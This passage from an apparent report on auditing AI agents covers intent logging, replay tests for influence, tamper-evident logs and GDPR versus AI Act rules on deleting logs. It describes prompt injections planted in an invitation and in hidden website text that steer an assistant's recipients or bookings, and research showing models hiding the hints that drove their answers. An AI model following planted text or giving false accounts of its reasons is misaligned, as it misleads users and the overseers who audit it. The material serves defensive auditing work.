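Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, comes closest to asking for the missing information. He argues that a log must record why an agent decided to act as well as what it did, and he proposes linking each action to the request behind it and recording the chain of reasoning. His code also writes an entry before the action. However, the sample entry in the paper has only four fields: the time, the session, the name of the action and the stage it has reached. The sample is meant as an outline, but a developer could easily adopt its format and fail to record why the agent acted.

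*Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that runs agents and records the links between model calls, tools, human decisions and their results. The software separately lists what went into the model's context, and it can identify which parts of this record are missing. The paper does not claim that one recorded event caused another. This restraint is useful because a document's presence in the context does not prove that the model acted on it.

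Industry practice is moving in the same direction. OpenTelemetry, an open project whose formats many companies use to monitor software, is developing common names for the steps of an agent's work so that different companies' monitoring tools can read the same record. OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions. Google's agent security guidance recommends logging inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning steps. Of the three, only Google's guidance covers anything close to intent. If the logged reasoning showed how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how documents influenced it, an investigator could probably reconstruct most of the sample entry.

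| Record | Main contents | Inferred intent |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, in Nian and colleagues | Tool, arguments, output, time and policy decision | No |
| PROV-AGENT, in Souza and colleagues | Prompts, replies, model details, tools and data | Only if it happens to appear in a prompt or reply |
| Audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues | Model versions, tests, approvals and people's reasons | For the deployment, not for each action |
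| Sample entry of Yu | Time, session, action and stage | An aim of the design, but absent from the sample |
| *Agent libOS* | Links between model calls, decisions, tools and results | No |
| *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* | Action, time, decision and details of any refusal | No |
| OpenTelemetry | Steps of an agent's work, under common names | Only if a developer adds a field for it |
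| Google's guidance | Inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning where feasible | Partly, within the reasoning |

The log in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* records an identifier and a message when the checker rejects or escalates an action, but leaves that space empty when the checker approves one. This gap matters because approved actions are the ones that do damage. Ruth's message to the team would have been an approved action.

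### When the stated reason is not the real one

The main objection to recording inferred intent is that a model's explanation may have little to do with what produced its behaviour. When a model writes "I chose Daniel's address from Ruth's contacts", it has no reliable access to the calculations that chose the address, and it produces text that is plausible in the circumstances. If the real cause was a sentence in the invitation, the entry could be convincing but false, and an investigator who trusted it would look for the cause in the wrong place.

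Chen, Benton and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, provided evidence for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models usually argued for the answer as though they had reached it independently.

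Like the invitation in Ruth's case, the hint in these tests is text in the context that changes what the model does, and the model may not mention it when explaining its action. The models' explanations were also longer, on average, when they left the hint out, so length and detail are poor signs of honesty.

These models are from early 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The questions were also artificial, because a model that can answer a question without help has little need to mention a hint. A model that takes an address from an invitation needs that source, which may make it easier to notice when the model fails to mention it.

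Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring whether a person can follow a model's reasoning (legibility) and whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer (coverage). Several leading models did well on these measures in late 2025. Good scores mean that a person can check the written argument, but the model may not have used that argument to reach its answer.

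### The entry as a commitment

The best reply to the objection is to treat the entry as a commitment rather than an explanation of the model's reasons. A builder's written quotation is useful even if the customer does not know why the builder chose that price, because it records what the builder agreed to do and the customer can compare it with the request and the finished work. Similarly, a reviewer can compare an entry written before the action with several things that do not depend on the model's honesty.

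| Comparison | Who can make it | Error it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| The inferred goal and Ruth's words | Ruth, or less reliably a second model | Misread request |
| The assumptions and the cited sources | Software for names, dates and addresses; a person for the rest | Wrong assumption |
| The cited sources and everything in the context | Software, by finding details that appear only in an uncited source | Planted instruction |
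| The expected effects and the proposed action | Software, before the action runs | An action that departs from the stated plan |
| The expected effects and the outcome | Software, if the service reports the outcome accurately | Faulty execution |

In the third comparison, if the assistant cites Ruth's request and her contacts, but the team list's address appears in the invitation and in neither of those sources, software can raise an alarm without any information about how the model works. The entry's false account of where the address came from exposes the planted instruction.

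The fourth comparison is the most valuable because it can prevent harm. Its weakness is that a model usually plans and acts consistently even when it has misunderstood the request. If the assistant wrote "Goal: tell the team" and then told the team, only someone who knew what Ruth wanted could object. This is a good reason to show her the goal before an irreversible action. She could read it in a few seconds, and she would probably notice the mistake if it said "Tell the team why Ruth is away".

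A model could also satisfy every comparison by writing a vague entry. "Handle Ruth's absence" is compatible with a message to Daniel, to the team or to the whole company. Required fields for the recipients and expected effects would make this harder. A developer could measure vagueness by inventing ten wrong versions of the action, for example with another recipient, an extra attachment or a different date, and counting how many a checker would reject based on the entry alone. An entry that lets the checker reject nine is a real constraint, while one that lets it reject only two is close to worthless.

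The comparisons cannot reveal every hidden influence. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to book a taxi to the hospital, and one company's website contains hidden text telling AI assistants to choose it. The assistant books that company and writes that the company has a car available at the right time. This is true, Ruth did ask for a taxi, and the booking matches the plan, so every check succeeds even though the assistant chose the company because of the hidden text. A commitment limits what the assistant may do, but it gives little information about why the assistant chose one option over another within those limits.

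Designers can close part of this gap by making the entry produce the action. One model would read the request and the documents and write the entry. A second, simpler program would receive only the entry and carry it out, so the entry would accurately record the action's immediate cause, whatever had influenced the first model. The invitation could still misdirect the message, but only if the model put the team list in the recipient field, where the gate or Ruth could see it. This works well for a message or a booking with a few clear details, but it is harder for a long task in which each step depends on what the assistant has just read.

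### Testing influence by running the task again

To test whether hidden text affected the choice of taxi, an investigator can remove the text and run the task again. This method does not rely on the model's explanation.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) sets out a careful version of this method. It keeps the instructions and tools the same but divides the rest of the context into pieces, such as the current goal, memories, retrieved records and untrusted notes. For each decision, it labels a piece invalid if the piece both lacks authority and pushes towards a competing value, recipient or action. An old memory about Daniel's birthday would not be invalid for the choice of recipient, since it has no bearing on it. The audit then adds or removes pieces and checks whether the action changes.

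*Agent libOS* discusses AttriGuard, a system that applies the same idea while an agent is working. AttriGuard runs a copy of the task with altered inputs and uses the result to judge whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted content.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one repeat is not enough to show whether the invitation affected what the assistant did. An investigator might run Ruth's task 20 times with the invitation and 20 times without it. If the message went to the team in 18 runs with the invitation and in one run without it, the invitation almost certainly made the difference. If the figures were 12 and 10, chance could easily explain the gap. The runs must also use simulated services so that they don't send real messages to Ruth's colleagues.

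Removing one piece at a time can miss the effect of pieces that support the same choice. If both the invitation and a saved memory pointed to the team list, the assistant might choose it even after the investigator removed either one alone. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that neither mattered. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* therefore also examines combinations of pieces, although the number of combinations doubles with each piece added. Ten pieces give 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs.

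Replay and recorded intent work best together. The investigator can use the entry to see which decision to examine and which source the assistant cited for it, and then begin with a few likely pieces of context instead of a thousand combinations. Replaying the decision then tests whether the cited source was the one that mattered. But replay requires the provider to still have the original model and the full context, and Ruth may have asked it to delete that context by then.

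### Short statements and full reasoning

The entry described here is much shorter than a full reasoning trace, the text many models generate as they work through a task. A trace can run to thousands of words and may include abandoned plans, repeated checks and guesses about the user. The two are useful for different purposes, though developers sometimes treat them as interchangeable. The objection about false explanations applies to both.

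For an engineer investigating a strange failure, the trace is usually a better starting point than a brief summary because it can contain clues that nobody thought to ask for. If the assistant wrote "the invitation says to use the team list, so I'll do that" halfway through its reasoning, an investigator would find the planted instruction at once. The model might leave that instruction out of a summary.

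But a trace doesn't always show which plan the model finally adopted. The model may consider telling Daniel, then the team, then nobody. Software can't easily compare such a text with an action, and Ruth will not read 2,000 words before approving an email. The entry's fixed fields require the assistant to commit to one goal, one list of recipients and one set of expected effects.

The trace also exposes more about the user. While deciding how to word the message, the assistant might speculate about Ruth's diagnosis, her prognosis and how her manager would react. The entry can leave this out, because it has to mention only the information the assistant plans to share or rely on. A provider could keep entries for months and delete traces after a few days, although a mistake Ruth discovered in the third week would then be harder to explain.

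## Auditing deletion when logs must be kept

If a provider keeps Ruth's log entries for months, deleting the chat and the saved memory does not delete her own words about treatment or the assistant's inference about why she will be absent. Both remain in the log entry for her message to Daniel. Under the sound rule, that entry is a derived memory because the assistant wrote it with her message in the context, so complete deletion would have to include it. But an investigator needs that same entry to find out why a message went to the wrong people.

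### Why an inference about illness counts as health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An entry that reads "absent every Tuesday afternoon, reason private" doesn't mention an illness, but a colleague might guess one. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2022 in case C-184/20, which is free to read on BAILII.

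A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation to declare his private interests. An ethics commission would then have published most of the declaration online, including his partner's name. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could have deduced his sexual orientation from it.

The Court concluded that data which disclose sensitive facts indirectly must receive the same protection as data which disclose them directly, since the rules would otherwise lose much of their effect. For health, the wording of the GDPR offered a counterargument: Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR defines health data to include data that "reveal" a person's state of health.

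The ruling covers only online publication and sexual orientation, and an action log has far fewer readers than a public website. But its reasoning extends to health and fits a log of inferred intent well, because Ruth's assistant has already made and recorded the kind of deduction that a reader had to make in the Lithuanian case.

### The duty to keep logs

By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the Act's record-keeping rule. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the article lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, including the input that produced a match. It has no such list for other systems,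 so it does not expressly require a provider to record a user's words or the assistant's inferences.

Two further articles set the retention period: Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) for providers, and Article 26(6) (in the European Commission's *Article 26*) for deployers, the people or organisations that use a system under their own authority. Both must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

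These duties cover only high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that moves Ruth's meetings and writes her messages would not normally qualify, though it might if her employer used it to evaluate staff. Ruth would have no duty to keep logs in any case, because the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' obligations, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

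The duties also do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that refuses to erase a log entry in 2026 therefore cannot rely on these articles.

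### When a provider may refuse to erase

Article 17(3) of the GDPR lists five situations in which the right to erasure does not apply:

- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task;
- public health;
- archiving, research and statistics;
- legal claims.

Each exception applies only as far as the processing is necessary, so a provider that needs only part of a record cannot use an exception to keep all of it.

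Once the AI Act's duties apply, the GDPR's legal-obligation exception will become circular, because the GDPR lifts the duty to erase data where another law requires storage, and the AI Act lifts the duty to store it where data protection law provides otherwise. If Ruth asks the provider of a high-risk system to erase a log entry after two months, neither provision states outright which duty prevails.

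The word "necessary" can be read as allowing the provider to keep a record of the event and erase the content. To monitor the system, the provider needs to know that a message went out, under which permission, and whether any check approved it. It can often know this without keeping Ruth's words or the reason for her absence. A regulator might still decide that some risks cannot be investigated without the content.

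The exception for legal claims is easier to apply to a particular dispute. If Ruth complains that the assistant told her whole team about the treatment, the provider has good reason to keep that entry until the complaint is resolved. The remote possibility that some user might sue is a much weaker reason to keep everyone's entries.

The Lithuanian judgment also suggests a way to keep less personal data. The Court thought a published declaration could refer to "a spouse" or "a partner" without the name and still expose a conflict of interest. An action log can similarly refer to "one contact" instead of Daniel.

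### Dividing the sample entry

A provider can split each log entry between two stores. The event log holds the information an auditor needs long term, with random labels in place of names. The content store holds the table that links labels to people, along with the personal details, which are encrypted under a key that the provider can destroy.

| Field | Event log | Content store |
|---|---|---|
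| User's words | A hash | Ruth's sentence |
| Inferred goal | "Notify one contact" | The reason for her absence |
| Assumptions and confidence | 95% and 80% | What the assistant assumed |
| Sources | Five random labels | The request, contact, invitation and two memories |
| Permission used | Gmail, with the scope "gmail.modify" | Ruth's account address |
| Expected effects | One message to one address | Daniel's address |
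| Can be undone | No | Nothing |
| Time of writing | 14:02:07 | Nothing |

The hash in the first row keeps the two parts connected. If the hash chain covered Ruth's sentence directly, erasing the sentence would prevent anyone from recomputing the chain. Instead, the software calculates a commitment to the content *m*,

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

where *r* is a random 128-bit number that it keeps beside the content. The chain then covers *c*:

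*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ eventₙ ‖ *c*ₙ)

After the provider destroys *m* and *r*, the event log still contains *c*, so every hash in the chain still matches.

The random number *r* keeps an intruder from guessing the sentence. Suppose the software hashed the sentence alone, and an intruder suspected that it named one of 10,000 diagnoses and one of five weekdays. An ordinary computer could hash all 50,000 possible sentences in less than a second, and a match would reveal the diagnosis. If the hash also includes *r*, and no copy of *r* survives, the intruder would have to guess a 128-bit number as well.

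*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, uses much of this design. Its hashes cover a digest of the content and the decision, but not the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. It never removes a row. An auditor can therefore distinguish a declared redaction from the missing or altered row that a provider would leave if it were hiding something.

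*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log in which the software calculates each entry's key from a key for the whole period, or epoch. Deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the epoch key exists, because anyone who has the epoch key can recalculate the entry's key. The provider must therefore destroy the epoch key too, but first, as with the per-period keys described earlier, it must give the remaining entries a new key. Linera's puncturable function avoids this work. A single key for all of Ruth's content is simpler, but it suits closing her account better than deleting one entry.

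The paper presents key destruction as a practical mechanism but does not claim that it satisfies the GDPR. Compliance also depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone could link the remaining metadata to a person.

Fixed expiry protects users who never ask for deletion. A provider might destroy all content keys after 30 days and keep the event log for six months, though mistakes discovered after the keys were gone would be harder to explain. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions against digitally signed instructions, suggests a partial remedy. It also stores commitments in place of sensitive details, so that someone can disclose the details later without the operator keeping them all. If Ruth's phone held *m* and *r*, she could produce them in a dispute, and the auditor could confirm that they matched the provider's log.

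### What the auditor can still verify

Suppose Ruth deletes the content of this entry and the auditor checks the assistant against five rules.

| Rule | Can the auditor still decide? |
|---|---|
| The assistant had permission to send mail | Yes, from the permission record |
| It wrote down its intent before acting | Yes, if an outside party received the entry's hash first |
| It asked before an irreversible action | Yes, if the log includes the approval |
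| It asked when its confidence was below 90% | Yes, from the percentages and the approval |
| It shared health information only with people the user had named | No, because this requires Ruth's words and the recipient's identity |

Nian and colleagues measure the share of rules that someone can decide from a log, which here falls from 100% to 80%. They treat privacy as a limit on what a provider may collect and keep, not as part of auditability, so their measure would fall by the same amount if the provider had carelessly failed to record the content. Auditors should report lawful redactions separately, or providers will have a reason to resist deletion to protect their scores.

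Before erasing the content, the provider can check the fifth rule and log the result, which preserves some of the information that would be lost. *Mandato* records the result of each rule it applies. After the erasure, the auditor must trust whoever ran the check and can no longer investigate a cause that nobody checked for. If the message had gone to the team, the redacted log would show that two addresses differed, but not whether the assistant had misread Ruth or relied on a false memory.

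### What a redacted log still reveals

The redaction marker shows that Ruth removed something from the log and when she did so. After 30 days, routine expiry removes everyone's content, so her entry looks like the rest unless the log keeps the exact date of each early deletion. A provider could process deletions in daily batches to make the date less informative, though a regulator might want precise times to check that erasure was prompt.

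The events that remain in a log can also reveal what was deleted. If the log shows that an assistant rearranged a calendar every Tuesday for three months and contacted an address at a hospital, a reader could infer, without the deleted text, that the user may be receiving medical treatment. Under the reasoning in C-184/20, such a log could still contain health data after the redaction. The provider should replace revealing addresses with labels and check what someone could infer from the events together.

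A request to forget a fact can repeat that fact, so the permanent record of the request should contain only the deleted item's label. Even labels can reveal how much depended on the item, as in the lineage graph that Ameur and colleagues leave unencrypted.

### How an auditor can test deletion

Saying that data has been deleted means that no copy remains, which is much harder to prove than to disprove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about logs. An auditor can prove that an agent broke a rule using one authenticated action and a complete record of what the agent was allowed to do. A signed log cannot prove that the agent never broke a rule, because the signatures remain valid even if an action was left out. Similarly, finding one surviving copy disproves a deletion, but a test that finds nothing rules out only the failures it could have detected.

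An auditor can test deletion by opening test accounts, giving each one an invented fact and then deleting that fact. The test with random codes described earlier relied on the assistant's answers, but an auditor with the provider's cooperation can also search the databases. She should plant a second code in each account and leave it there, because if her search misses that code, failing to find the deleted one is not evidence that it is gone. She should also plant some facts in ordinary sentences, because a summary can paraphrase an illness but is unlikely to paraphrase a code.

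A pass shows that deletion worked for the kinds of data the auditor planted, in the places she searched. It doesn't show that the provider treats real users the same way, since its staff might recognise the test accounts. She can reduce this risk by keeping the test accounts secret until the search and by including real users who have agreed to take part.

An auditor can test deletion with paired accounts, as in BEMULA. Both accounts receive the same history, but only one asks the assistant to forget a fact. The auditor must also ask about unrelated facts to detect the blanket refusals that Xie and colleagues found.

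An auditor can test for lasting influence by adding a third account that never contained the fact. Suppose the auditor asks 50 assistants in each group to schedule a meeting. If 25 of those that deleted the record of Ruth's treatment avoid Tuesday afternoon, compared with 10 of those that never had it, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the deleted fact is probably still affecting their choices. A pass means that any remaining influence is too small for the test to detect. The test can't detect retained data that the assistant never consults.

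**Inspection of storage and backups.** Ding and colleagues propose a test protocol that compares snapshots of an agent's stored state with the events that should have changed it. After a deletion, for example, an auditor could check whether summaries and permissions changed as well as the original record. Their pilot showed that current memory software does not expose some of the information the protocol requires, so an auditor may need direct access to the databases.

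To check backups, she can have the provider restore one on an isolated machine and try to read the deleted test facts with every key the provider still holds. If one of 40 backups still contains a readable copy and she checks 10 at random, she has a 75% chance of missing it. A pass shows only that the storage she inspected held no readable copy that day in the forms she searched for. A backup or copied key that nobody disclosed to her could still exist.

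**Signed deletion receipts.** ForgetAgent issues a receipt after deleting an item. A useful receipt would give the item's label, the time, the stores the provider cleared, any copies it kept under an exception, and the date the last backup expires. It should not describe the deleted fact.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the provider's signing key issued the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. A receipt is still useful because, if a copy of the data turns up later, the user can show what the provider claimed. It serves much the same purpose as the sworn statement that the FTC required from Everalbum.

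These four tests mainly concern stored records. If the provider also trained a model on the data, the auditor needs other methods. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey by Xue and colleagues, divides these into behavioural methods, which examine a model's responses, and parametric methods, which examine its weights or values calculated from those weights. Passing a behavioural test shows only that the chosen questions did not reveal the data. Parametric methods can give stronger guarantees, but the provider has to grant access to the model's internals.

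Xue and colleagues also review how a provider could exploit weaknesses in either kind of evidence to deceive an auditor. The provider could simply show her a properly retrained model while still using the old one to answer users. She would have to confirm that the model she examined was the one in use.

### Who should hold the logs

The provider has the systems that produce a log and the engineers who can interpret it, but it also has the strongest reason to leave out its own failures. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. The sample is small, but the result is easy to explain, since a hash chain protects whatever the software writes, including a false entry.

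*Mandato* leaves the log with the operator, who seals batches of records with trusted timestamps. Its design paper claims that an auditor can then verify the log's integrity and completeness without trusting the operator. The integrity claim is sound for sealed records, but the completeness claim holds only if every action has to pass through the software that writes the log. If an agent can send a message by another route, the sealed log will be missing that message and still pass every check.

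Sending hashes to an outside auditor does not solve this problem, because the provider still chooses what to hash. The auditor needs a record from someone who observed the actions independently. Ruth's mail service could supply one. If it counted four messages from her assistant and the log had three, the auditor would know one was missing without reading any of them.

A deployer may be the worst choice to hold the content. If Ruth's employer supplied the assistant, the employer's administrators might be able to read why she was absent, which she may have wanted to tell only Daniel. The AI Act requires an employer to inform workers before it uses a high-risk system at work, but that does not stop administrators from reading the logs. The employer could keep the event log to meet its legal duties, with the content encrypted under a key that its administrators do not have.

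Ruth could hold the content key herself, perhaps on her phone. The provider could then read the content only with her help, and she could erase it by destroying the key. But losing the phone would destroy the evidence, and a user who wanted to hide her own misuse of the assistant could destroy it deliberately. Someone who controlled her phone, such as an abusive partner, could read everything. A second key, divided between the provider and an independent body so that neither could use it alone, would preserve access for serious investigations. Erasure would then require destroying that key too.

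Regulators will also have a right to some of this information. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation they need for their work through the authority that supervises the product. The Act does not require giving them every user's private content. In C-184/20, the Court counted the number of people with access as a factor in how serious an intrusion is. This supports giving auditors the event log by default and opening the content only for a specific case, with a record of who read it.
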